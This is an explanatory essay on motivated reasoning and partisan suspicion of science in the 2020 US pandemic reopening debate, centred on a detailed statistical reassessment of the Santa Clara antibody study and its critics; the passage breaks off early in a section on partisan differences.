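# Motivated Reasoning and Political Suspicion of Science in the 2020 Reopening Debate

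## What was the reopening debate, and what is motivated reasoning?

The reopening debate was the argument in the United States, from April 2020 on, over when and how to lift pandemic stay-at-home orders and reopen businesses and schools. People on all sides appealed to scientific findings about COVID-19, many of them only weeks old and still in dispute. Opinion also split by party: in a mid-July poll, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to see the pandemic as a major threat, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In a polarized world, what does ‘follow the science’ mean?*

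Motivated reasoning is one proposed explanation for such a split. In psychology, the term means weighing evidence in a way that serves a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only a wish to be accurate. In politically motivated reasoning, that conclusion is the one the person's political group holds.

### From the first orders to the autumn

States and territories had the power to order people to stay home. California became the first state to use it, on March 19, 2020. By the end of May, 42 states and territories had issued mandatory orders, affecting 73% of US counties, according to *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

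On April 16 President Donald Trump presented *Opening Up America Again*, a three-phase plan for lifting pandemic restrictions that left the final decisions to governors. Before entering the first phase, a state was supposed to see 14 days of falling reports of flu-like and COVID-like symptoms, along with 14 days of falling cases or a falling share of positive tests. Its hospitals also had to be able to treat every patient without crisis measures, and it needed a testing program for health workers at risk. To enter each later phase, the state had to meet the criteria again and show no sign of a rebound.

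The next day Trump urged supporters on Twitter to "LIBERATE" Minnesota, Michigan and Virginia, which all had Democratic governors. Miller and Sedensky (2020), in *Trump pushes states to lift virus restrictions during briefing*, reported that protesters had already gathered in at least six states. More than 3,000 had turned out in Michigan, where the crowd resembled a Trump rally. The protesters also had an economic grievance, since at least 22 million Americans had by then lost their jobs in the crisis. Protest and caution both crossed party lines to some extent. Demonstrators gathered in Idaho, which had a Republican governor, and Wyoming's Republican governor refused to rush reopening without more testing.

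On April 20, Georgia, Tennessee and South Carolina announced that they would ease their restrictions (Axios, *3 Southern states will begin to ease coronavirus lockdowns*, 2020). Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, let gyms, salons and bowling alleys open on April 24, the day Alaska became the first state to end its stay-at-home order. Trump publicly objected to Kemp's decision, saying "It's just too soon" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Two administration officials told the Associated Press that he had approved the plan in private, which he denied. Kemp maintained that new cases and hospital visits had leveled off enough to reopen, but *Georgia businesses reopen cautiously amid coronavirus worry* (Bynum, 2020) described infections and deaths as still rising.

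Oster, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in Number and Distribution of COVID-19 Hotspot Counties*, tracked counties where cases were climbing fast. Nationally, the number of these hotspots peaked at 175 in early April, stayed below 75 a day from mid-April to early June, and reached 179 in early July. The epidemic had also shifted from the Northeast toward the South. In March and April, 40% of counties in the Northeast and 10% in the South met the hotspot criteria; in June and July, the figures were 9% and 28%.

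Several governors changed course. In late June, when confirmed cases reached a record 40,000 a day, Texas closed its bars and Florida banned drinking at bars, according to KQED's *Confirmed U.S. Coronavirus Cases Jump to All-Time Daily High*. At least 19 states had paused or reversed their reopening by about July 1, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. Two weeks later, confirmed cases passed 75,000 a day.

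Schools then became the main point of dispute. On July 8 Trump threatened to cut funding if they did not open, called the CDC's guidelines for them "very tough & expensive," and suggested that Democrats wanted schools shut until the November election. Education Week (2020) observed that his officials repeated the threat while also calling reopening a state and local matter. CIDRAP's *US sets daily COVID-19 record* reports that California, by contrast, told schools in its worst-affected counties to start the year online. County data in *Pattern Recognition of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States* show that cases nationally peaked in late July, fell until mid-September and then rose steeply into the winter.

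### What the early data could not settle

Three factual questions ran through all of this: how deadly the virus was, how far it had spread, and how much the restrictions achieved.

A disease's deadliness is usually expressed as its infection fatality rate, which is deaths divided by all infections, including undiagnosed ones. In spring 2020 both numbers were uncertain. Thousands of people had died with COVID-19 symptoms but had never been tested, many of them in nursing homes. When New York City began counting probable COVID-19 deaths in April, it added nearly 3,800 deaths and raised its toll by more than half.

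The count of infections was even less reliable than the count of deaths, because tests were scarce and official figures included only people who had managed to get one. At the end of June, the United States had about 124,000 recorded deaths and 2.4 million confirmed infections, a ratio of roughly 5%. Federal health officials put the true number of infections at about 20 million, which lowers the ratio to 0.6%. Neither ratio is a proper estimate of how deadly the virus was, because deaths trail infections by weeks and the death count was incomplete. But people who wanted to describe the virus as a mass killer or as a manageable risk could each cite a ratio that supported them.

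The obvious remedy was to measure seroprevalence, the share of a population with antibodies that indicate past infection with the virus. Multiplying that share by the population gives an estimate of total infections that does not depend on who got tested while ill. But antibody tests were new and sometimes wrong, and the people who volunteered for a survey might not represent the wider population. For these reasons, an April survey in Santa Clara County, California, became the most contested study of the period.

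Experts were open about how little they knew. McAndrew and Reich (2022) polled specialists in disease modeling between February and May 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. In five of the surveys, they asked how many COVID-19 deaths the country would report by the end of the year. The low end of the experts' pooled range varied from 6,000 to 118,000 across those surveys, and the high end from 517,000 to 1.7 million. The eventual count was 336,802. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, wrote in March that deaths might be as few as 10,000 or might approach levels unseen since the influenza of 1918, according to Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*.

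Working out what the restrictions achieved was even harder, because people had changed their habits before they were ordered to. *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders* reports that the share of District of Columbia residents staying home rose from 27% before mid-March to 54% two weeks later, before the local order. Moreland and colleagues found that people moved around less after orders took effect in almost every county they could measure. But movement also fell across the country after California's order, and it rose after Alaska lifted its own, even in places where orders were still in force. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of an order from that of fear, news or example. Moreland and colleagues did not try to estimate the effect on illness or deaths.

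The evidence on children was also hard to interpret. In a South Korean study, people aged 10 to 19 passed the virus on at home more than any other age group did, though the result came with an important caveat. Researchers in Iceland found no case of a child infecting a parent. The Icelandic researchers also found that children catch the virus less easily, but that finding concerned children under 10. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, though a parent who heard about only one of them on television would not have known that.

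Some of the disagreement was about priorities rather than facts. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, gave the Monitor the example of two schools that each face a 10% risk of an outbreak. One has older pupils from well-off homes who can learn remotely, and the other has younger pupils, many of whom rely on subsidized lunches. Leaders might reasonably keep the first shut and open the second. A person can accept every finding about the virus and still favor or oppose reopening, so their position on reopening is poor evidence of how they interpret science.

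### The projection of 2.2 million deaths

The best-known projection of the period came from Imperial College London. On March 16, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Report 9* that 2.2 million people in the United States and 510,000 in Great Britain would die if nobody tried to slow the epidemic.

They obtained it from a simulation that placed virtual people in households, schools and workplaces according to census data, and spread the infection through contacts there and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. At that rate, with no change in behavior, 81% of the population would eventually catch the virus. The team then applied fatality rates by age, from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80, which averaged 0.9% for the British population, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. For the United States,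 81% of 328 million people is about 266 million infections, and 2.2 million deaths is a little over 0.8% of those infected.

The fatality rates rested on a preprint, a research paper made public before peer review. The critique *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* pointed out that the preprint came from the same team and drew on deaths in China, a handful of flights and one cruise ship. A journal published the paper two weeks after the projection appeared. Preprints give governments results while they are still useful, but before outside reviewers have examined them.

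Ferguson and colleagues projected the 2.2 million American deaths only for the "(unlikely) absence" of any control measures or spontaneous changes in behavior, and elsewhere they called such spontaneous changes highly likely. They projected that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly would still leave 1.1 to 1.2 million Americans dead. Much stricter measures, switched on and off over two years, cut the projected British toll from 510,000 to between 8,700 and 39,000, depending on how early each round began.

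A forecast of this kind estimates roughly how many people will die if nobody acts. It could be proved wrong only if nobody acted and the number of deaths turned out very different. Americans did act, some under orders and some voluntarily, so the 336,802 deaths reported in 2020 neither refute nor confirm the projection, and subtracting them from it does not show how many lives lockdowns saved. A fair test has to examine the forecast's parts, such as the assumed fatality rate, or use the scenario closest to what people really did.

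*COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a later critique of the restrictions, misstates the forecast of 2.2 million deaths by dating them "by mid-April." Ferguson and colleagues had said that intensive-care beds could run out in the second week of April, but they expected daily deaths to peak only after about three months.

Other forecasts did fail. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, whose models White House officials often cited, projected in early May that US deaths would level off at about 134,000. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* records that the toll passed 150,000 before the end of July. That month the institute began issuing separate projections for different policies, which was closer to what the Imperial team had done from the start. Trusting modelers less because of the IHME's miss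 was a response to a real error, but doing so because 2.2 million Americans had not died meant misreading the Imperial team's conditional projection.

### Accuracy motives and directional motives

Wanting something to be true is only one of many reasons people make mistakes. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda explained how it could do so by distinguishing two kinds of motive. A person with an accuracy motive wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional motive wants a particular answer. She argued that both motives influence which beliefs and rules of inference people bring to a problem. Accuracy motives favor the ones people consider most appropriate, and directional motives favor the ones most likely to produce the desired conclusion.

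Much of the evidence for accuracy motives came from experiments in which some participants expected to have to justify their judgments to others. In a simulated murder trial, these participants were less swayed by the evidence they heard first, but only if they were told before hearing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. This suggests that the motive changes how people take information in, not just how they report their views. Trying harder does not always help, and in another experiment participants who expected to justify themselves thought more about irrelevant details and so gave them more weight.

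Kunda's theory depends on directional motives having a limit. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Faced with strong enough arguments, they often accept conclusions they dislike. A student who wants to believe she will succeed recalls her good grades more readily than her bad ones, and then draws what looks to her like a fair inference. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity," a phrase she borrowed from earlier researchers. The student does not notice that she searched only part of her memory, or that she could have argued the opposite if she had wanted to believe it.

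If Kunda is right that people can persuade themselves only of views they can find respectable-looking reasons for, the spring of 2020 was close to ideal for directional reasoning. Fatality estimates varied so widely that people could find such a reason for almost any view.

Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, which is crediting or discounting evidence according to whether it fits what one already believes, whatever the source of that belief. The two can be told apart when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict. If a restaurant owner fears that the virus is very deadly but badly wants to hear otherwise, and she seizes on a weak study with a low fatality rate, she is engaging in motivated reasoning, since the study contradicts what she believed. A nurse with no stake in reopening who dismisses the same study because it does not match what he has seen on his ward shows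 confirmation bias. People can also make mistakes out of ignorance, with no wish or prior opinion involved. A man who takes the count of confirmed cases for the count of infections will overestimate the fatality rate, and an explanation may be enough to correct him.

Motivated reasoning is hard to measure because most people's wishes and beliefs agree. Kunda acknowledged that critics in the 1970s had reinterpreted every supposed demonstration of it without mentioning motives. These critics argued that people drew self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible.

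### Bayes' rule

To judge whether someone has overreacted or underreacted to a finding, one needs a standard for how far a belief ought to move. Bayes' rule supplies it. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4, the rule is:

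posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

When people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, that does not prove that any of them is biased. Suppose two neighbors disagree about whether their county has had at least ten times as many infections as its official count, and an antibody survey then reports that it has. Tests err and volunteers are not typical residents, so suppose a survey of this quality would give that result 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so each neighbor should multiply their odds by 3. The one who started at 20% moves from odds of 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. The one who started at 60% moves from 3:2 to 9:2, or about 82%. Both have responded correctly to the survey, yet they are still 39 points apart, compared with 40 before.

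Now suppose the doubter wants the claim to be false. She notices that the survey relied on volunteers and declares it worthless. That amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, so she stays at 20%. Had the survey failed to find the extra infections, the correct ratio would have been 40/80, or one half. She would have accepted that result despite the volunteers and dropped to about 11%. The survey can therefore lower her belief but never raise it. Her complaint about volunteers may be sound, but she is biased because she would have raised it against only one of the two results.

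## What did the Santa Clara antibody study show, and how sound were the objections?

In early April 2020, a team based mostly at Stanford University tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 tested positive. From this the team concluded that the county had 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and that the virus killed one or two of every 1,000 people it infected, compared with the roughly nine that the Imperial College modelers had assumed. Within days of the preprint's release on April 17, statisticians objected that 50 positive tests could not support such figures.

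### Recruitment through Facebook

Eran Bendavid, an infectious-disease doctor, led the survey described in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020). Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine, was the senior author, and John Ioannidis was also on the team. They placed Facebook advertisements aimed at county residents, and 3,285 adults registered within 24 hours. Each could bring one child. On April 3 and 4, participants drove to one of three sites, two parks and a church, where staff drew a little blood from them in their cars. Technicians then tested the blood with a rapid kit that works much like a home pregnancy test.

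Recruiting through Facebook was fast and suited a county under a stay-at-home order, but it let people select themselves. The Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health-law center at Harvard, pointed out that with tests so scarce, people who suspected they had already had the virus had a reason to sign up. Marm Kilpatrick, a disease researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said in BuzzFeed News' *Two Big Studies Say There Are Way More Coronavirus Infections* that he would have written to randomly chosen addresses instead. Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the preprint. They also named a bias in the other direction, toward people healthy enough to drive to a test, and said the overall effect was hard to determine.

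### From 1.5% to "50 to 85 times"

Fifty positives among 3,330 people is 1.5%. Getting from there to the headline took two adjustments.

The sample was not representative of the county. Women made up 63% of the sample but half of the county, and Hispanic residents made up 8% of the sample but 26% of the county. The team therefore weighted each participant by dividing the county's share of people with that sex, ethnicity and zip code by the sample's share. If a group's share of the sample was a third of its share of the county, each participant from that group counted as three people. The weighting raised the positive rate from 1.5% to 2.8%.

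Much of that increase came from very few people. In figures Bendavid and colleagues released ten days later, 4.9% of Hispanic participants (13 of 266) tested positive, compared with 1.0% of white participants. Weighting by ethnicity alone would raise the overall rate to about 2.3%, and those 13 people would account for more than half of it. If six of them had tested negative, the estimate would have been much lower.

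In *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, published in Chance, Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who became the study's best-known critic, raised further objections to the weighting. He argued that the county's 58 zip codes were too many to adjust for reliably with 50 positive tests. He also objected that the team had not weighted by age, although people over 64 were 5% of the sample and 13% of the county. His last objection was that researchers can defend many ways of weighting the same data, which give different results.

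The second adjustment was for errors in the test. Using the manufacturer's figures for the kit's accuracy, the team estimated that 2.5% of the county had been infected. With figures from a small trial at Stanford, the estimate was 4.2%. In a county of 1.94 million, that is 48,000 or 81,000 infections, compared with 956 confirmed cases on April 1. The "50 to 85 times" range came from these two best estimates and left out the margin of error around each. With those margins, the estimates ran from 1.8% to 5.7%.

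To estimate the fatality rate, the team divided projected deaths by estimated infections. Fifty county residents had died by April 10, and the toll was growing by 6% a day. Allowing three weeks between infection and death, the team projected 100 deaths by April 22. With 48,000 to 81,000 infections, that gave a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%. BuzzFeed News compared this with roughly 0.1% for seasonal flu.

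### Sensitivity, specificity and false positives

A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people it correctly reports as positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people it correctly reports as negative. A test with a specificity of 99.5% wrongly flags one uninfected person in 200. These errors hardly matter where infection is common, but where almost nobody has had the virus, false positives can outnumber true positives.

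Positive results come from infected people whom the test detects and from uninfected people whom it gets wrong:

observed rate = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction that the team and their critics both used:

true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 1.5%, a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the estimated prevalence is 0.010/0.795, or about 1.3%. About 16 of the 50 positives are then false. If the specificity is 98.5%, the estimated prevalence is zero, because the test would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people even if none had been infected.

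The table below repeats the calculation for other specificities. It keeps the sensitivity at 80% and leaves out the weighting.

| Specificity | False positives expected if nobody was infected | Estimated prevalence | Infections per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.9% | 38 |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% | 26 |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% | 13 |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| 98.1% | 63 | below zero | none possible |

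The team did not know the test's specificity precisely enough to tell which row applied. The manufacturer had tried the kit on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic and reported two false positives. A Stanford laboratory tried it on 30 more and found none. Two false positives in 401 samples gives a specificity of 99.5%, but a somewhat less specific kit could produce the same result by chance. The team's 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical margin of error, ran from 98.3% to 99.9%.

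The last column also shows how much the headline figure depended on the weighting. Without weighting, the data would imply 38 infections per confirmed case even if the kit never gave a false positive, or 45 if its sensitivity were also as low as the Stanford trial suggested. None of the team's assumptions about the kit would bring the unweighted estimate to 50.

Weighting also gave the team a partial answer to their critics. With the weighted rate of 2.8%, the formula still gives a prevalence of about 1.7% at a specificity of 98.5%. The team wrote in the preprint that their estimate would fall below 1% only if specificity was under 97.9%. However, that margin depends on the same few heavily weighted positives.

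### What the reanalyses found

One objection concerned a plain mistake in the margin of error. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jeffrey Spence, a geneticist at Stanford, explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020) that the team had wrongly divided by the number of survey participants. In the preprint's worked example, this amounted to assuming that the manufacturer had measured the kit's specificity on 3,330 samples instead of 371. The published intervals were therefore too narrow.

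Gelman raised the wider problem on April 19 in a blog post, *Concerns with that Stanford study of coronavirus prevalence* (2020). He wrote that the study's authors "owe us all an apology" for avoidable errors, and newspapers repeated that remark far more often than his reasoning. He and the statistician Bob Carpenter then published an alternative analysis, *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020). They put a prior on each unknown (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity) and used Bayes' rule to find which combinations could plausibly have produced both the survey's 50 positives and the kit's record in trials. Without weighting, their 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 1.8%.

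Bennett and Steyvers (2020), two psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, independently reached a similar result. *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* gives a range of 0.3% to 1.7%, or 0.5% to 3.2% with the team's weighting. The lower limit depended on their prior, which treated values very close to zero as unlikely. With a flat prior, the weighted interval began at 0.01%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) explains why the team's original formula did not show this. For these data the probability has a second peak at zero, but the formula approximates around a single best estimate.

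The county already had nearly 1,000 confirmed cases, so the true infection rate was clearly above zero, as Gelman told The Stanford Daily. His objection was that the survey's results would have looked much the same with no infections at all, so they could not show whether the official count was low by a factor of 5 or 50.

### The revision, and a clue in the symptoms

The team published a second version on April 27. By then they had gathered 13 sets of known negative samples, 3,324 in all, with 16 false positives. Specificity was again 99.5%, with a much narrower interval of 99.2% to 99.7%. They replaced the faulty calculation and reported a weighted prevalence of 2.8%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. They also revised "50 to 85 times" to 55 times, with a range of 26 to 95.

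Fithian objected to combining the 13 sets as if they were one large trial. The kit had given no false positives in one set of 1,102 samples and four in a set of 150. A constant error rate of 0.5% would produce about five in the first and one in the second. Accuracy evidently varied with the laboratory, the batch or the kind of blood, and nobody knew which set the Santa Clara survey most resembled. The team had already answered part of this objection. Three of the sets, including the 150, dated from after the virus had appeared and might have contained undiagnosed infections, and leaving them out raised specificity to 99.6%. Undiagnosed infections do not explain the three false positives among 108 plasma donors from before the pandemic.

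Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the kit's accuracy vary between laboratories. When they allowed wide variation, prevalence could be anywhere from 0% to 16%, because only three trials had measured sensitivity. With a tighter and more realistic limit, the range was 0.1% to 2.1%. Bhattacharya has answered that an approach this sensitive to small differences between laboratories would invalidate nearly all clinical tests. His reply is weaker for a survey like this one, in which only 1.5% of tests were positive. A doctor testing a patient with symptoms can tolerate a false positive rate that drifts between 0.5% and 1.5%, but in this survey a rate at the top of that range could account for every positive test.

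| Analysis | 95% interval without weighting | 95% interval with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Bendavid and colleagues, first version | not given for corrected prevalence | 1.8–5.7% (widest limits) |
| Bennett and Steyvers | 0.3–1.7% | 0.5–3.2% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, first data | 0–1.8% | none |
| Bendavid and colleagues, second version | 0.7–1.8% | 1.3–4.7% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, revised data | 0.1–2.1% | none |

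The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Without weighting, they nearly agree on the upper limit, and none of these intervals reaches 2.5%, the low end of the original estimate. They disagree about the lower limit and about how far to trust the weighting. Outsiders cannot settle the question of weighting because the individual records are not public, as Gelman and Vehtari (2022) noted in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* when they reran the analysis.

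The second version listed test results by symptom, and these support the team on the lower limit. Of the 188 participants who had lost their sense of smell in the previous two months, 21 (11.2%) tested positive. If the kit had been giving false positives at random, even at a rate of 1.5%, it would have flagged about three of them. So roughly 18 of the 50 positives were almost certainly real on this evidence alone, which puts the rate in the sample at half a percent or more. Gelman and Carpenter's model used only the totals, so it could not take this into account. It was reasonable to suggest on April 17 that every positive might be false, but much less so after April 27.

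The same figures make the problem of self-selection look worse. To test for it, the team calculated that if people with a recent cough and fever had signed up at three times the normal rate, this would have added only two to four positives. But cough and fever barely predicted a positive test. The same assumption about people who had lost their sense of smell gives about 13 extra positives, a quarter of the total, and lowers the unweighted prevalence from 1.2% to about 0.8%. It is unknown whether these people did sign up at that rate.

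The peer-reviewed version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), added age to the weighting and again reported 2.8%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.2%. It estimated 53,000 infections, about 44 times the roughly 1,200 confirmed cases and below the range that had made the news. Some of the team had already conceded the statisticians' central point in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), where Ioannidis, Bendavid and two colleagues wrote of the original data that "we cannot reliably differentiate true positives from false positives." They regarded the extra 2,953 samples as the remedy.

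Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, a review of the first version of the preprint of the same title, summarized the survey fairly. The reviewers accepted that fewer than 5% of residents had antibodies, but not that infections were 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases.

### How deadly was the virus?

These doubts also apply to any fatality rate calculated from the survey. By April 22, 94 people had died of COVID-19 in the county. The team divided that by their weighted estimate of 54,000 infections and got 0.17%. Using their unweighted estimate of 23,000 infections gives 0.41%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a separate estimate that 0.9% of Californians had been infected by early April. If the same share of Santa Clara residents had been infected, the fatality rate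 would be a little over 0.5%.

New York provided an early check on the Santa Clara fatality rates. A state survey announced on April 23 found antibodies in 21% of those tested in New York City, or about 1.7 million people if the sample was representative. The city had already counted more than 10,000 confirmed and probable deaths, so at least 0.6% of those infected had died. At the Santa Clara rates, that many deaths would have required between 5 and 8 million infections in a city of 8.4 million. Bailey (2020) made this argument in *Critics Say a Pair of California Antibody Studies Contain Critical Statistical Errors*, before the New York survey appeared.

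Later research showed that no single infection fatality rate describes the virus, because the risk rises steeply with age. Levin and colleagues, in *Assessing the Age Specificity of Infection Fatality Rates for COVID-19* (2020), combined antibody surveys from many countries and estimated a rate of 0.002% at age 10, 0.01% at 25, 0.4% at 55, 1.4% at 65, 4.6% at 75 and 15% at 85. They attributed most of the variation between places to the ages of the residents and of those infected. The same virus can have a rate of 0.2% in a young population that keeps it out of nursing homes and 1% in an older one.

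Ioannidis's own review, *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* (2021), found a median rate of 0.23% across 51 locations worldwide. Bhattacharya cites it as confirmation of the Santa Clara result. But the median was 0.57% in locations with more than 500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, and the United States had about 1,000 per million by the end of 2020. Part of that gap arises because a higher fatality rate itself produces more deaths per million. Even so, the worldwide median is a poor guide to the risk Americans faced, and the Imperial team's assumption of 0.9% for Britain, which has an older population, looks more accurate than the Santa Clara figure would have implied.

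### The op-eds, the email and the airline founder

Critics also attacked the people who ran the study. On March 24, before collecting any data, Bendavid and Bhattacharya had argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that projected death tolls might be far too high. Ioannidis had made a related argument in *Stat* a week earlier. Some observers told BuzzFeed News that the team seemed to have rushed to prove a theory it already held. Right-wing and libertarian websites quickly used the results to argue against the shutdown, although Bailey's article on the statistical errors appeared in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine.

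The op-eds show what two of the authors expected to find, but not that the findings were wrong. The op-eds were also more careful than their critics implied. In *Dr. Jay Bhattacharya Reveals Stanford University's Attempts To Derail COVID Studies*, Bhattacharya says the argument of the *Journal* article was that the fatality rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, and that only an antibody survey could narrow it down. Times Higher Education's *Virus politics raising public pressure on US scientists* reports that Gelman himself saw some merit in both the accumulating criticisms and the defenses.

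The recruitment email was a more serious matter because it could have changed the data. Bhattacharya's wife, Catherine Su, wrote to a parents' mailing list at their son's school to promote the study. BuzzFeed News reported that she told parents it would reveal whether they could "return to work without fear." Bhattacharya says she wrote without his knowledge, and the second version of the preprint mentions that someone gave a mailing list inaccurate information about the study's purpose. An email like that appeals most to people who think they have already had the virus, which would inflate the estimated infection rate. Bhattacharya argues that it lowered the estimate, because it drew in wealthy, healthy families and infection was more common in poorer areas. Both effects are plausible. The team capped sign-ups from the overrepresented zip codes, but that could not correct for any self-selection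 within a zip code.

David Neeleman, the founder of the airline JetBlue, gave $5,000 toward the study. His business had nearly stopped, so he had an obvious interest in reopening. The first version thanked "many individual donors" without naming him and stated that the funders had no part in the research. Bhattacharya says the money went to a Stanford gift account, covered less than 5% of the costs and paid none of the authors. Scientific American published a defense of Ioannidis that quoted him as saying he had received "zero dollars" and cited an outside law firm's investigation in his support. A donation of that size from an interested party is worth disclosing by name, but it gives no reason to think the test kit was less accurate or the formula wrong, and anyone could check both directly.

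### Bhattacharya's account

In a first-person account, Bhattacharya describes the episode as an attack on academic freedom. He writes that Stanford colleagues who were developing a rival antibody test complained about the survey, and that medical-school leaders then set up an informal committee, which he calls the "Star Chamber." He says the committee tried to control the study's methods, demanded to approve any manuscript and ordered the researchers not to talk to reporters. The Stanford Daily reported at the time that the university had asked the researchers not to discuss criticisms of the study, which supports part of his account. Stanford later held a fact-finding review. Bhattacharya says the review included some criticisms of the study but found no fault with the team, and that the university refused to announce the outcome.

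Bhattacharya's most important factual claim is that a rival laboratory retested most of the people with positive results. He says the committee had the team invite all 50 back, and 47 came. The laboratory's more elaborate test found antibodies in 31 of them and did not confirm the other 16. A specificity of 99.5% would produce about 16 false positives in the survey. Bhattacharya says the head of the laboratory refused to let the team publish the result. If his account is accurate, the retest is good evidence that the specificity was near 99.5% on the days of the survey, and it would answer much of Fithian's objection. It would not address self-selection or the weighting.

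Other parts of Bhattacharya's account are weaker. He says that Gelman "later recanted" his harsh criticism, but Gelman's article in Chance does not read like a retraction, since he writes there that the revised intervals were still much too narrow. Bhattacharya also describes the 0.2% fatality rate as 17 times lower than the 3.4% the World Health Organization had announced in March. The 3.4% was a ratio of deaths to reported cases, not to infections. The Imperial team's 0.9% is the better comparison, and it is about five times as high as the 0.2%. Bhattacharya also says that the 0.2% left out nursing-home residents, but the Santa Clara team had divided all of the county's deaths by their estimate of infections.

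Bhattacharya later co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, an October 2020 statement against lockdowns. In April 2025 he became director of the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, and in February 2026 he also became acting director of the CDC.

### Evidence and truth

In the *Chance* article, Gelman distinguishes what data can support from what is true. He accepts that infections might have been 50 times the official count, but objects that the survey provided only weak evidence for it. He observes that scientists and policymakers tend to forgive people who overstate their evidence if the conclusion turns out to be true. He thinks the team could honestly have said that their data fitted almost any low prevalence, and that they believed in the higher figures for other reasons.

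If the official count was too low by a factor of 10 and the kit's specificity was 99.0%, the survey should have produced about 46 positives. If the count was too low by a factor of 25 and the specificity was 99.5%, it should have produced about 49. The team found 50. For someone unsure of the kit's specificity, the likelihood ratio between those two accounts is close to 1, so by Bayes' rule the survey's total should barely change their opinion about which is right. Later confirmation of either account would not make the April evidence any stronger.

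Gelman did not think statistical mistakes were unethical, even in heavily publicized work, but he thought it was unethical to ignore errors that others had pointed out. By that standard, the team's record is mixed. They revised the paper within ten days and thanked their critics, but they continued to report intervals that he considered too narrow.

Critics would not have had equally good grounds for every objection if the result had been different. The objection about false positives depends on how many people test positive. *MIT’s science magazine misrepresents critics of Stanford study*, another of Gelman's posts, makes this point about surveys in general. If 500 of the 3,330 participants had tested positive, the virus would have looked even less deadly, but a specificity of 98.5% could have explained at most 50 of those positives. The objection would therefore have been weaker against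 a result that opponents of lockdown would have welcomed more. If only five people had tested positive, the kit could hardly have been producing many false positives, and critics would have had to ask how many infections it missed. The objection to the mistake in the margin of error would have applied in either case.

Self-selection is different because its likely direction matters. If people who suspected they had been infected were keen to enroll, a high count is suspect and a very low one is more convincing. A critic could therefore fairly have stressed self-selection in April but ignored it if the survey had found almost nobody with antibodies. In that case, though, the critic would have had to take seriously the opposite bias, toward healthy volunteers.

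The political objections hold up worst in this comparison. If the survey had pointed to a fatality rate of 1%, the *Wall Street Journal* article would have made the researchers more believable, because their result would have contradicted their own expectations, and few reporters would have cared about $5,000 from an airline founder. Some of that asymmetry is legitimate, because researchers make many choices that outsiders cannot see and are more likely to recheck an unwelcome result than a welcome one. That is a reason to trust the weighting a little less, since it involved the most discretion, but it does not affect whether two false positives in 401 samples can establish a specificity of 99.5%.

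## Did Republicans and Democrats read the same evidence differently?

Surveys, phone records and interviews leave little doubt that Republicans and Democrats drew different conclusions from the same news about COVID-19 in 2020, and that they behaved differently too. These sources are much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because Republicans and Democrats also followed different news outlets, faced different local outbreaks and stood to lose different things from a shutdown.

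### How far apart the parties were

In *Polarization and Public Health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used location data from a large sample of smartphones to show that people in more Republican areas stayed home less. The difference remained after they controlled for local restrictions, population density, and local cases and deaths, so looser rules and fewer infections in Republican areas do not fully explain it. They also surveyed individuals and found that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much distancing they reported, the risk they thought they faced, and how bad they expected the pandemic to become.

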